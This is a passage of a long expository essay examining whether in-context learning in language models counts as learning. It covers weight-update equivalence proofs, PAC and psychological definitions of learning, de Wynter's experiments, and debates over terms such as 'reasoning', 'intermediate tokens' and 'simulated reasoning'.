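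With single numbers in place of lists, the proof is simple arithmetic. Suppose that W is 3, and that attention produces 2 for the query alone and 4 when the context is present. With the context, the result is 3 × 4 = 12. Without it, the result would also be 12 if W were 6. The context therefore has the same effect as adding 3 to the weight. For lists, where a is the output of attention without the context and a′ is the output with it, the smallest change that works is

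ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / |a|²

This is a rank-one matrix, meaning the product of one column of numbers and one row. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to the type of layer used in Google's Gemma models and to all the layers of a network together.

This equivalence does not show that a prompt trains the model, because the model never makes the change to W. Dherin's group describe the change as part of a different computation, "never performed on the hardware", that would give the same output. The change also depends on the query. If attention gave 5 for another query without the context and 6 with it, the equivalent weight would be 3 × 6 / 5 = 3.6, an increase of 0.6 instead of the 3 needed for the first query. No single new value of W would work for both queries, whereas training produces one set of weights for all later queries.

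The equation also holds for any weights, including the random ones a network has before training. A network that outputs nonsense therefore undergoes the same kind of "weight change" when someone adds examples to its prompt. Dherin and colleagues also show that the changes from successive tokens can be written as steps of gradient descent, but they point out that any series of changes can be, given a suitably chosen measure of error. Redescribing the effect of a prompt as a weight change, as the theorem does, doesn't by itself show that the model learns, just as describing its work as matrix multiplication doesn't show that it can't reason.

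In their experiments with a transformer trained on regression, the implied weight changes pointed in much the same direction as the changes from actual fine-tuning on the same examples, and reduced the error in a similar way. The theorem doesn't guarantee this similarity, so it is evidence that the model's use of the examples resembles training. In a one-layer transformer, the researchers also combined the changes for up to 100 queries into one fixed change, which worked fairly well for queries outside that set. Both results come from small models trained on regression, so they have the same limitation as the earlier work on gradient descent.

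### Improvement with context as a result of training

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, start from the training objective instead of the mechanism. They argue that a model trained well enough to predict the next token must get better at it as the context grows, whatever its architecture, because extra information can't make an ideal predictor worse on average. If the statistics of the text stay the same from one position to the next, the average uncertainty about the next token never rises as the context gets longer.

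Suppose a model trains on records of coin flips. Half the records come from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and half from a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. At the start of a record, an ideal predictor gives heads a 50% chance. After one head, the first coin is nine times as likely as the second, and the chance of another head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. The table gives the average uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip.

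| Flips seen so far | Average uncertainty about the next flip |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.59 |
| Very many | 0.47 |

The improvement holds only on average. After a head and then a tail, the two coins are equally likely again, and the uncertainty is back at one bit.

How much a model gains from context depends on the text it trained on. If every training record came from the same coin, earlier flips would not help predict the next one. If the only regularity were that a 1 never follows another 1, the model would need only the previous token. Ordinary text comes from many sources, so the context reveals much more about each document, and predictions can keep improving far into it. Riechers and colleagues calculated how uncertainty should fall for several artificial languages, and transformers trained on those languages came to match the calculated curves. They conclude that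 in-context learning is not an exotic ability that happens to emerge in language models.

This conclusion depends on a broad definition of in-context learning, similar to the one Olsson's group used. If the term covers any improvement in prediction as the context grows, a good language model must learn in context. The derivation also applies only to text like the training data, and Riechers's group leave other cases for later work. Prompts with flipped or invented labels, the main evidence for task learning, may be very different from anything in that data.

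The derivation applies to any architecture, so it is compatible with induction heads, gradient descent and methods nobody has discovered. Even a lookup table like Blockhead could show the same fall in uncertainty without running any learning procedure on the flips.

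## Whether "in-context learning" is learning

Whether a lookup table learns from coin flips depends on what learning is. By the best-known definition in machine learning, a program learns from experience if its performance at some class of tasks improves with that experience. KDnuggets' *The Essence of Machine Learning* (2018) attributes this definition to a 1997 book by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. It doesn't mention a procedure, but other definitions have additional requirements.

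### Twenty examples and a fresh context

Suppose a prompt contains twenty film reviews, with "foo" after the positive ones and "bar" after the negative ones. A model labels 50% of new reviews correctly without these examples and 90% with them. It has learned by Tom Mitchell's definition, because its accuracy improved with experience. Its accuracy returns to 50% in a fresh context without the examples, but the definition sets no minimum time for an improvement to last. The definition also doesn't restrict how the examples help, so task recognition counts as learning too, as when randomly labelled examples raised scores in experiments by Min and colleagues.

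The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a stricter definition in 1984, called "probably approximately correct" or PAC learning. A learner receives random examples that follow an unknown rule, and comes up with a rule of its own. Its error is the probability that its rule gives the wrong answer for a new input. The learner must satisfy

Pr[error ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest error that counts as approximately correct, and δ is the largest acceptable chance of exceeding that error. (They are unrelated to Højer's ε and δ.) If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, then at least 95% of random sets of examples must lead to a rule that is wrong for at most 10% of new inputs. Given enough examples, the learner must do this for any ε and δ above zero and any distribution of inputs.

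Whether twenty examples are enough depends on how many rules the learner has to choose from. Suppose there are only two, the right one and one that is wrong for more than 10% of reviews. The chance that the wrong rule fits all twenty examples is at most 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, which is more than the 5% allowed. With 29 examples it falls below 5%. For a thousand such wrong rules, the same calculation gives 94 examples.

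A language model may need few examples because its training has narrowed the options. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved that if the training text is a mixture of hidden tasks, a model with frozen weights can learn those tasks efficiently from examples in a prompt. They add that in this setting the model is identifying a task more than learning it. A model can therefore meet the PAC definition of learning through task recognition alone. That definition also doesn't require the learner to remember its rule after the test, so it doesn't matter that the model starts afresh in each new context.

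Whether the change lasts matters to many psychologists. *Learning in Plants*, a paper about the sensitive plant *Mimosa pudica*, lists what psychological definitions of learning have in common. The change in behaviour must come from experience rather than something like fatigue, and it must persist in situations where the behaviour is appropriate. If a user opens a fresh context and asks for "foo" or "bar" again, the behaviour from the earlier context would still be appropriate, but the model can only guess, so by this standard it hasn't learned.

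Some researchers who study behaviour define learning without requiring a lasting change. *Preparing for Life After Birth*, on newborn mammals, counts any change in behaviour that results from direct experience, and allows for short-lived memories. Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, cite a list of more than 50 definitions and propose one meant to cover people, animals, groups and machines. By their definition, a system learns when processing information from its environment changes the system's properties in a way that alters how it can behave and how it reacts to the same information.

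They illustrate the last part with someone who reads that Paris is the capital of France. If she has learned it, she will react differently when she reads it again. A language model also reacts differently to a sentence that has already appeared in the same context, since induction heads make the repeated words more probable. In a fresh context, it reacts as it did the first time. The proposed definition sets no minimum duration, so the answer depends on whether a model's activations count as properties of the system.

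### De Wynter's argument

De Wynter (2025) argues in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* that in-context learning fits the PAC definition. The model is the learner, the examples in the prompt are its training data, and the item at the end is the test. The definition doesn't restrict how a learner gets from examples to answers, so a model can count as learning without changing its weights.

This shows that a prompt can have the form of a learning problem. A model that ignored the examples in its prompt would still fit that form, but as a learner that fails. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether a model learns a particular task, and they make up most of the paper.

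De Wynter also makes the definition harder to satisfy, though he presents the change as a rewording that leaves the original framework intact. His learner has to do well on inputs from other distributions, and not only on new inputs from the same distribution as its examples, as Valiant's does. A learner that has seen only short strings may be unable to tell which of several rules applies to long ones.

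De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine tasks, with up to 100 examples per prompt and 1.89 million predictions per model. He used artificial data so that the models would have to rely on the examples rather than on their training. Some prompts contained only examples, and others added instructions, a formal description of the task or a worked chain of thought. He deliberately mislabelled 5% of the items, so a model that had learned the right rule would score at most 95%.

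The table gives the average score across models for the best combination of prompt and number of examples. The last column is for prompts with nonsense in place of the instructions.

| Task | Best average | Best average with scrambled instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Find the pattern "abcabb" in a string | 94% | 92% |
| Check that a path visits every point of a network once | 89% | 68% |
| Check the final balance of a vending machine | 81% | 78% |
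| Decide whether a string has an even number of zeros | 80% | 80% |
| Check moves that fill a gap in a path through a maze | 77% | 74% |
| Check the result of adding items to a stack and removing them | 73% | 56% |
| Check a complete route through a maze | 63% | 54% |
| Check that one string is the reverse of another | 61% | 51% |
| Calculate the final balance of a vending machine | 16% | 8% |

All the tasks except the last have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

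### What the experiments found

Accuracy generally rose with the number of examples and peaked, on average, at 50 to 100, far more than the handful that "few-shot" suggests. When prompts contained only examples, the average score for filling a gap in a maze path was 9% with two examples and 77% with 100. Random guessing would score 50%, but the models scored lower with two examples because de Wynter counted answers in the wrong format as errors. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning the answer format, and only the 27 points above chance show that the models learned anything about the mazes.

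TechTalks' *Is LLM in-context learning real learning?* (2025) gives an example of the scrambled instructions: "Every zumpus is a shumpus. Polly is a lorpus." The examples stayed intact. In four of the nine tasks, the best score with scrambled instructions was within three points of the best with meaningful prompts. The scrambled instructions didn't mention counting zeros, so the model must have worked out the task from the examples, even if it already knew the rule from training. In the other five tasks, scores fell by 8 to 21 points, in three cases to near chance, so de Wynter's conclusion that wording matters little once there are enough examples doesn't hold for them. When he also scrambled the written steps in chain-of-thought examples, accuracy averaged 23%, mainly because many answers were in the wrong format.

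To see how well the models handled unfamiliar inputs, de Wynter used five test sets that were progressively less like the examples. In the pattern task, for instance, the average string grew from 40 characters to 179. Accuracy fell by about 0.4 points from each test set to the next when the prompt had only examples, and by 1.4 points when it had a chain of thought. For GPT-4o with a chain of thought, it fell by 2.7 points each time, or about 11 points from the first test set to the last. Chain-of-thought prompts gave the best scores on four tasks but were also the most sensitive to these shifts. De Wynter suggests that they tie the model too closely to patterns in the particular examples.

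Most of these average losses are small for a method he calls "brittle". But the averages include tasks the models could hardly do even with familiar inputs, where accuracy had little room to fall.

Scores also differed widely between tasks that are formally alike. A device with a fixed number of internal states can find "abcabb" or check a route through a maze while reading the input once, yet the models' best average was 94% on the first task and 63% on the second. The stack and reversal tasks both need a device with added memory, and their scores were 12 points apart. De Wynter takes these gaps as evidence that in-context learning has limited use as a general method. But the formal classes describe how much memory is enough to solve a task, not how many examples a learner needs. The gaps are evidence against the models being general-purpose learners, but they don't show whether the models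 learned the tasks on which they did well.

De Wynter also compared the models with conventional methods such as decision trees. The conventional methods beat the models' best average on three of the five tasks where he tried them, but they had 2,000 training examples and the language models had at most 100.

In a smaller experiment, a version of the Qwen 2 model with random weights produced gibberish and scored zero, however many examples it got. The trained version could use the examples, and with twenty of them it scored 61.6% on counting zeros and 73.5% on finding the pattern.

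De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is "mathematically a form of learning, albeit not a robust one". He calls it learning because of the form of the problem, and not robust because accuracy falls on unfamiliar inputs. That fall matters so much because he added a requirement to the definition of learning that accuracy hold up on such inputs. By Valiant's original standard, the score on the pattern task would be good evidence of learning. In the abstract on Microsoft's website, de Wynter calls in-context learning "an effective learning paradigm, but limited". The February 2026 text is less favourable and leaves out "effective".

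All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and de Wynter excluded reasoning models because he could not control their chains of thought. He expects these models to do better but to have similar weaknesses.

### No changed weights and no lasting effect

None of this answers the objection that a model with frozen weights can't learn at all. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, JWS (2024) asked what could be doing the learning if the weights are fixed, and whether there was a better name for it. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager similarly relied on frozen weights to deny that chatting gives a model new beliefs.

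One reply in the discussion of the post said that training doesn't change the chips either, only the numbers in their memory. A model's activations are also numbers in a chip's memory, and they change as the model processes examples. According to the reply, anyone who insists that the activations are learning and the model isn't should also say that when a person learns something for less than a minute, a temporary state of the neurons is learning and the brain isn't.

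Lasting memories in people begin with such passing states. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) describe how the brain stabilises a fragile new memory during or soon after learning, then strengthens it by replaying it later. If someone learns a door code in the morning, uses it all day, and forgets it after a blow to the head that evening, it would be odd to say that she never learned it. So learning can't always require a lasting change.

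The comparison with human short-term memory is incomplete, because a person's short-term memories can become permanent and a language model's activations don't turn into weights. Behrouz and colleagues compare current models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new long-term ones. A sceptic can accept this and say that a person with amnesia holds a door code in mind without learning it. People use "learn" both for holding something in mind briefly and for remembering it long term.

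The objection also requires both a lasting change and a change to the weights, but either can occur without the other. A developer could save the activations that a model computed from the twenty film reviews and load them again a year later. The model would still label good reviews "foo", with its weights unchanged. Another developer could fine-tune a model on the same reviews, test it, and restore the old weights an hour later. Most people in machine learning would call the fine-tuning learning, though only the first case passes the psychologists' test of persistence.

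Weights and activations therefore differ partly in where information is stored and how long the software keeps it. Transformers also generalise differently from what they learn in context than from what they learn in their weights, as *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) points out. Such differences are a reason to study the two kinds of learning separately. *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does so, but still treats both as ways for a model to acquire new tasks.

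### Saved notes and long contexts

Persistence is harder to judge when a model can save notes. If an assistant writes "foo = good review, bar = bad review" in a file, and the software adds the file to every new context, the assistant will use the labels correctly for months. Experience has changed its behaviour, and the change has lasted, but its weights are the same.

One could say that the model has learned nothing, because it reads the rule from the file each time and goes back to guessing without it. But the assistant as a whole, consisting of the model, the file and the software, meets the psychologists' standard. Lövdén and colleagues allow a system to be made up of smaller systems, and even count a group of people as a system. On their definition, the assistant can therefore have learned even if the model has not.

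Notes preserve only what the model writes down. A rule about two labels fits in one line, but models in the experiment by Kossen and colleagues had to learn two people's writing styles from their messages. A short description of each style might leave out the details that made the messages recognisable. If so, the assistant would have to save the messages and process them again in each new context.

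A long context poses a similar problem even without notes. If a conversation goes on for weeks and the examples stay within the maximum length, the model keeps using them throughout. It never starts a fresh context, which would show that nothing had lasted. If the software eventually drops the examples to make room, the model forgets them, but people forget things too. A definition that requires a lasting change needs to specify how long the change must last and under what conditions.

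The limits of this kind of memory matter to users whatever it is called. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that the lack of continual learning, the ability to keep learning from new experience, was "a huge bottleneck" for AI. Someone who accepts that the twenty film reviews taught the model something can still agree with him, because his complaint is that models don't retain what they learn.

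### Is the label too narrow?

Some researchers complain of the opposite, that people use "in-context learning" for too few things. Lampinen and colleagues apply it to any kind of sequence in which earlier items help to predict later ones, provided that knowing the position in the sequence isn't enough to predict them equally well. This is close to the broad sense that Riechers and colleagues use. Learning a task from labelled examples is then a special case, as are following an instruction, playing a role, continuing a series of measurements and benefiting from practice problems without solutions.

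The simplest case they describe is a memory task in which a model receives an item and has to repeat it after a delay. They admit that this hardly seems to count as learning, but a trained model can do it with items that are new to it. Ordinary sentences involve something similar. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", a model has to use the context to work out that "it" is the trophy. If the last word were "small" instead, "it" would be the suitcase.

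Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that such a broad definition may seem to make the term empty. They reply that a model clearly learns something if it reads a truly new definition and uses it to answer later questions correctly. GPT-3's sentence about "farduddles" is a modest example. They consider it a small step from there to a model that keeps track of which new character in a story owns which pet.

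Cases linked by a series of small steps can still be quite different, however. The spectrum that Lampinen and colleagues describe also includes subject–verb agreement, as when a model predicts a plural verb because the subject was "boys". Few people would say that a reader learns something from "boys" and applies it at the verb. The similarity may still be useful to researchers if the same mechanisms underlie both cases, which they consider possible but don't establish.

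They also propose tests that can distinguish the cases without deciding where learning begins. Researchers can check whether a model acquires something new or recovers a task from training, whether it can learn the same thing from examples, instructions or explanations, and how flexibly it applies the result. A model that has learned a function from pairs of whole numbers might be able to apply it to fractions or explain it in words, while one that has picked a plural verb after "boys" has much less that it could apply elsewhere.

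Behrouz and colleagues extend the label further, to training itself. They describe a model as a set of parts that update at different rates. In an ordinary transformer, attention responds to every new token, while the feed-forward weights don't change after training. Behrouz and colleagues say a part is learning in context whenever it adapts to its own stream of input. Pre-training, the initial training on a large body of text, therefore also counts as in-context learning, with all of that text as the context.

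They define in-context learning as a model's ability "to adapt itself to and learn from a given context". This already includes the word "learn", so it can't show that adapting to a prompt is learning. They define learning separately as acquiring useful memory, and a memory as any change in the network that an input causes. If this includes changes in activations, useful adaptation to a prompt is learning by definition. The term "in-context learning" also no longer marks the contrast Brown and colleagues introduced it for, between training and what a model does with a prompt afterwards.

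The broad usage turns persistence into an engineering problem. On this view, a model does not retain the twenty film reviews because nothing passes from its fast-changing parts to its slow ones. Behrouz and colleagues designed a model, Hope, whose several memories update at different rates, so that some information fades quickly and some lasts longer. Hope has no sharp boundary between weights that never change and activations that disappear with the context, so an objection based on frozen weights would not apply.

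## What the names do and what could replace them

Behrouz and colleagues broadened "in-context learning" to include training itself. Other researchers would rather replace the borrowed words with names that imply less, and the complaint behind their proposals is older than language models.

### A program called UNDERSTAND

In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott made fun of bad habits in AI research. He admitted to having these habits himself, according to a summary by Ireson-Paine. One was the wishful mnemonic, a name that describes what a researcher hopes part of a program will do, such as UNDERSTAND for the main loop. The loop runs the same way under any name, so the name is no evidence of understanding, but it can mislead people, including the researcher. McDermott allowed that the loop might do some part of understanding, but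 he advised calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it did.

His advice applies almost literally to some current models. As Højer notes, Alibaba's Qwen models put their chains of thought between markers labelled "think", and an engineer could label them "G0034" instead. But a language model processes the words in its context, so a name there can change what the model does. Melanie Mitchell's essay *Can Large Language Models Reason?* reports that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt substantially raised scores on several tests. That may be because worked solutions often follow such phrases in the training text. McDermott's test is therefore safest when researchers change names only in their own descriptions, not in the prompt.

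Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, applied McDermott's complaint to newer systems. Her examples include an IBM executive who said the company's Watson program could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and the lead researcher on AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, who said it "thought it would win". She also objects to naming tests after abilities, as in the "General Language Understanding Evaluation". When programs outscored people on tests like this, headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Mitchell says that the tests measure only narrow versions of these abilities, and that programs can often pass them by using shortcuts.

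She even counts the term "machine learning" as wishful, because people can use what they learn in different contexts and machines often can't. De Wynter added a similar requirement to the PAC definition of learning.

Researchers could reply that such words are only shorthand, and that IBM's scientists know Watson doesn't read as people do. Mitchell answers that the shorthand misleads the public and the press, and can unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems. The headlines support her claim about the press, but the one about experts is harder to establish, because experts may choose a word to express a view they already hold.

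### Borrowing in both directions

Researchers in a new science often need words before they have worked out what they are describing, so they borrow them from neighbouring fields. Floridi and Nobre (2024), in *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds*, describe how AI researchers took "learning", "memory" and "attention" from the study of minds and brains, while brain scientists took "encoding", "channel" and "information processing" from computing. In brain science, attention means giving priority to signals that matter for what a person or animal is doing, whereas in a transformer it is a calculation of how much each token contributes to another. Floridi and Nobre consider the similarities superficial.

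When psychologists and engineers borrow each other's words, machines and people can sound alike before anyone has compared them. If psychologists say that people process information and engineers say that computers reason, the claim that both reason by processing information may seem like a discovery, even though part of the resemblance would come from the borrowed words.

Floridi and Nobre also quote John McCarthy on how he named the field. He had once agreed to call a collection of papers "Automata Studies" because his colleague Claude Shannon thought "artificial intelligence" was too flashy, and he was disappointed when the papers they received were about automata. So he used "artificial intelligence" when he sought money for a summer study in 1956. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried the neutral "complex information processing", but McCarthy recalled that people in any field could say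 their information was complex too. A replacement for "reasoning" could have the same problem if it is so neutral that it could describe almost any process.

### Banning the word

Before replacing a word, it helps to know whether people disagree about anything besides its meaning. Chalmers starts *Verbal Disputes* with a story from the philosopher William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees on how the man and the squirrel moved, so the dispute is only about what "go round" means.

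Chalmers's test for such disputes has three steps:

1. Ban the disputed word, along with its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that the two sides still disagree about, and that is part of the original dispute. Roughly, this means that settling it would lead reasonable people to settle the original dispute too.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is at least partly about the facts. If there isn't, it is probably verbal.

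Bubeck says that OpenAI's model reasoned its way to the unit distance proof as a human would, while Kambhampati thinks that such models do something closer to retrieval. Without using the words "reason", "think", "infer" or "retrieve", they could still disagree about whether a similar model would have found the proof without the most closely related papers in its training data. They could also disagree about whether altering a key step in the chain of thought would have led the model to a faulty proof. Kambhampati holds that the words in the chain hardly matter, so he should expect many alterations to do no harm. Both disagreements are about the model, but if the two men agreed on the results of all such experiments and kept arguing, the remaining dispute would be about the word.

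One person says a model learned from the twenty film reviews labelled "foo" and "bar", because its accuracy rose. Another says it didn't, because the improvement is gone in a fresh context. Chalmers suggests replacing the disputed word in such cases with numbered versions. Here, "learning₁" could mean improving with experience, and "learning₂" could mean improving in a way that carries over to a fresh context. Both people agree that the model did the first and not the second, so their dispute is verbal.

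A dispute about the same reviews can also be factual. Suppose one person thinks the examples only pointed the model to a task it had already mastered, and another thinks the model acquired a new rule from them. Even if they avoided the word "learning", they would still disagree about what the model would do if someone swapped the labels, and an experiment can settle that question.

The test has an exception, because some concepts may be so basic that banning the words for them leaves no way to state the disagreement. If a language's only moral word were "good", people who could not use it could not express a real moral dispute. Boghossian's 2012 account of inference might fall under this exception, since he accepted that following a rule could not be explained in simpler terms. Someone who shares that view could say that banning "infer", "reason" and "take to support" leaves no way to state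 the dispute over whether models reason.

A verbal dispute can also have practical consequences. Chalmers mentions laws, contracts, and words such as "torture" that imply a judgment. "Reasoning" implies a favourable one, so the word may affect how much people trust a product even when everyone agrees on how it works.

### "Inference" and "intermediate tokens"

Højer suggests that "inference" could replace almost every mention of "reasoning" in his paper. He prefers it because it lacks the psychological associations of "reasoning", which many people treat as a mark of intelligence. It also has established technical meanings. In statistics, inference means drawing a general conclusion from a sample, and in machine learning it usually means prediction. Engineers also use the word for running a trained model.

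These meanings specify very little about mechanism. A model performs inference whether it links Dallas directly to Austin or works out Texas first. The word also covers both a single forward pass and thousands of them, so it hides the difference that intermediate steps make.

Outside statistics and engineering, "inference" isn't neutral. Boghossian's taking condition is a condition on inference, so a philosopher could easily read "language models perform inference" as granting what Højer denies.

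Kambhampati and colleagues propose "intermediate tokens" for the text that a model produces before its solution. The term excludes summaries written for users afterwards. It also excludes commands to other programs, because those must have a meaning outside the model. These exclusions make it more precise than "complex information processing". The term also implies nothing about what the text does, so a row of dots, an irrelevant maze trace and a correct calculation can all be intermediate tokens.

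That neutrality helps at the start of an investigation, but it becomes a limitation once researchers have found a difference between tokens. In the problem about binary digits, a calculated number led the model to correct its answer, and "intermediate tokens" doesn't distinguish that number from filler. The name also covers only the text, so people still need a verb for what the model does with it.

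Kambhampati and colleagues propose "derivational trace" as another neutral term, one that also covers text from people and conventional programs. The term is less neutral than they suggest, because it implies that the text records a derivation. In their maze experiments, models trained on shuffled traces found correct paths even though very few of the traces they produced were valid.

### "Simulated reasoning"

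In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue that simulated reasoning is real, although the word "simulated" usually suggests otherwise. They add that it is only one part of what people do when they reason. They define reasoning broadly as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and they claim that this ability can be purely behavioural.

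Kempt and Lavie draw their main support from how people reason. Children learn much of it by copying others before they grasp any principles. Adults use rules of thumb they can't justify, and often know how to do something without being able to say how. Kempt and Lavie also compare simulated reasoning with Kahneman's fast thinking. They conclude that understanding and intention are useful for reasoning, but that some kinds of reasoning don't require them.

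They then apply this to reasoning models, which imitate a person thinking through a problem aloud. The models can use their own output to test an approach, find a mistake and try again, which produces information that was not in the prompt. Kempt and Lavie conclude that this imitation is reasoning because it serves the same function. They accept that it is brittle, because the models lack common sense and experience of the world, and one wrong step can make everything after it wrong.

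Kempt and Lavie consider several other interpretations. Felin and Holweg hold that people reason from beliefs about causes, while models only compute outputs from data. Van Rooij and co-workers argue that recreating human-like cognition by computation would take an impossible amount of resources. Kempt and Lavie reply that models can correct themselves and do much else, and that pointing out how they differ from people leads us to underestimate them. They also mention the idea that models are "fuzzy reasoners", which work with vague truths rather than uncertain ones.

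A more generous interpretation is that the written steps describe a symbolic process inside the model. Kempt and Lavie think this is possible but see little reason to believe it yet. Their view doesn't depend on it, because they count the written process itself as reasoning.

Whether a simulation of something is also an instance of it depends on what is being simulated. A simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet, but a simulated calculator gives real sums. If reasoning is whatever reliably gets from a problem to its solution, then a simulation that does this is reasoning, just as the simulated calculator is calculating. On Brandom's account, reasoning is more like a wedding, since two actors who exchange vows on stage aren't married afterwards. Kempt and Lavie's argument works for the first kind of account, but it gives a follower of Brandom or Boghossian little reason to change their mind.

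Blockhead, the imaginary machine that looks up all its answers, is also a problem for their definition. If reasoning is purely behavioural, Blockhead reasons. They could exclude it by saying that it doesn't solve problems through its own intellectual capacity, but that is a claim about what happens inside the machine, and behaviour alone can't establish it.

The word "simulated" fits some of the evidence about how models work poorly. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers, whether or not its steps resembled a person's. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it doesn't imitate the method taught in schools. The word draws attention to the model's human-sounding text and away from the computation that produces each token.

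Kempt and Lavie's dispute with Højer is mostly verbal by Chalmers's test, because they would have little left to argue about if neither side could use the word "reasoning". They all accept that models learn patterns from text, that a chain of thought improves the answers, and that nothing guarantees the logic is correct. Højer requires reasoning to be logical and systematic, while Kempt and Lavie require it to solve problems.

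### "Task location" and "context-directed extrapolation"

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3 sometimes did better with a well-written instruction than with examples. An instruction contains no worked examples to learn from, so GPT-3 must already have been able to do the task in those cases. They suggested that the examples helped it in "locating an already learned task".

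Calling this "task location" makes a definite claim about mechanism, which experiments can support or contradict. The name fits the finding by Min and colleagues that random labels often do little harm. It fits badly where models identified which of two researchers had written a private message, because no training text could have taught them those two people's styles. The models may have located the general task of comparing writing styles, but the examples still had to supply the styles, and the word "location" doesn't cover that.

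*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial, 2025) proposes the name "context-directed extrapolation" for something between repetition and human-like reasoning. A model extends patterns from its training data, and the context determines which patterns it extends. In the paper's example, the prompt contains "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =" and the model answers 12. On its own, "8 + 3 =" would most likely lead to 11, so the examples must have directed the model to a different rule, a + b + 1.

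They distinguish three situations. If the training data closely matches the task, memory is enough, and the model looks like a parrot. If the data is less similar but the prompt points to the right patterns, the model can extrapolate, which may look like advanced reasoning. If the prompt doesn't point to suitable patterns, or none exist, the model makes things up.

Some of their evidence comes from a planning task with coloured blocks. GPT-4 found a working plan for 35.6% of the problems, compared with 78% for people. When researchers replaced terms such as "blue block" with unrelated words, GPT-4's score fell to 0% without an example and 2% with one, although the problems had the same structure. We would expect this drop if GPT-4 relied on familiar descriptions of the task.

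The name fits too many mechanisms. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues say that in-context learning relies on training data whether it works by Bayesian inference, gradient descent or something else. That is plausible, but then the name doesn't help anyone choose between these explanations. The name also sets no limit on how far a model can extrapolate, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could count as a very long extrapolation, just as it could count as very approximate retrieval.

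Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues use a scale from education research to say that models can "understand", which includes classifying and comparing, but can't "apply" what they know to new problems where nobody has supplied the relevant generalisation. The proofs of 2026 are hard to reconcile with this. They don't count success at tasks for which a model has had special training, such as chess, and current models train heavily on mathematics. But practice on other proofs doesn't supply the idea for a new one, and finding that idea looks like applying knowledge in their sense.

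### What generous and grudging names cost

Kambhampati and colleagues blame the word "thinking" for misdirected research as well as misplaced trust. For example, DeepSeek's model produced longer text as training went on, and DeepSeek took this as a sign of improved reasoning. Other researchers then tried to shorten the text and described the result as more efficient reasoning. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the training method spreads the reward for a correct answer evenly over all the tokens, which can encourage longer text. Someone who called the text "intermediate tokens" might have looked for this explanation sooner.

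A word that may credit models with too much can also lead researchers to good experiments. Bogdan and colleagues looked for sentences in chains of thought that expressed plans or second thoughts, and found that such sentences had large effects on the answer. Floridi and Nobre worry that the word "learning" encourages misguided comparisons between children and language models. But a comparison can reveal differences, as when people and models made opposite mistakes on altered riddles. The word does harm when researchers assume a similarity without testing it.

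Names that understate what models can do also have drawbacks. In 2021 Bender and co-workers called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that the models string words together according to probability without understanding them. Kempt and Lavie think the phrase was once apt but now leads people to underestimate what models can do. People who think of a model as a parrot may use it less cautiously and see less need to regulate it. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues add that the phrase could slow the use of models where they would be helpful. They also say that exaggerating what models can do feeds fears of uncontrollable AI and could undermine public trust.

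These are predictions about how people react to words, and neither paper tests them. Kambhampati and colleagues cite an experiment in which people accepted more wrong answers after seeing a chain of thought, but it doesn't test the predictions either. It varied whether participants saw the text, not what the text was called, so the text itself may have persuaded them.

Researchers could measure the effect of a name by showing everyone the same text, headed "Reasoning" for some participants and "Intermediate tokens" or "G0034" for others. They would need to count how often people reject right answers as well as how often they accept wrong ones, because a heading that made people suspicious of everything would reduce misplaced trust but also make them ignore good answers.

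### Horsepower

Borrowed words sometimes lose their old meaning without doing any harm. "Alcohol" comes from an Arabic word for a fine powder used as eyeliner. People still say the sun rises, though hardly anyone thinks it moves around the Earth. Floridi and Nobre doubt that anyone can reform the vocabulary of AI by decree, but because of these examples they hope its meaning will change as people learn more.

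Their main example is horsepower. In the late 18th century, James Watt wanted to show customers that his steam engine could outdo horses. He estimated that a mine horse could lift 33,000 pounds by one foot in a minute, or 550 foot-pounds per second, and made this a unit of power. People now use the word without assuming that an engine works like a horse. The essay in Quanta Magazine ends with the same comparison, and its author plans to treat "reasoning" the same way until scientists have a clearer account of what the models do.

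The comparison with horsepower works best when "reasoning model" names a product category. If the phrase means only a model trained to write a long text before it answers, people can use it without taking a position on whether the model reasons, much as they can call a car "200-horsepower" without making a claim about horses.

But Watt compared engines with horses only by the amount of work they did, and he gave a number that others could check. He didn't suggest that an engine worked like a horse inside. Bubeck's statement that a model reasons "like a human would" is about how the model works, and there is no agreed unit or measurement for checking it. "Sunrise" became harmless only after astronomers had worked out what moves around what, and researchers don't yet have a comparable account of language models.
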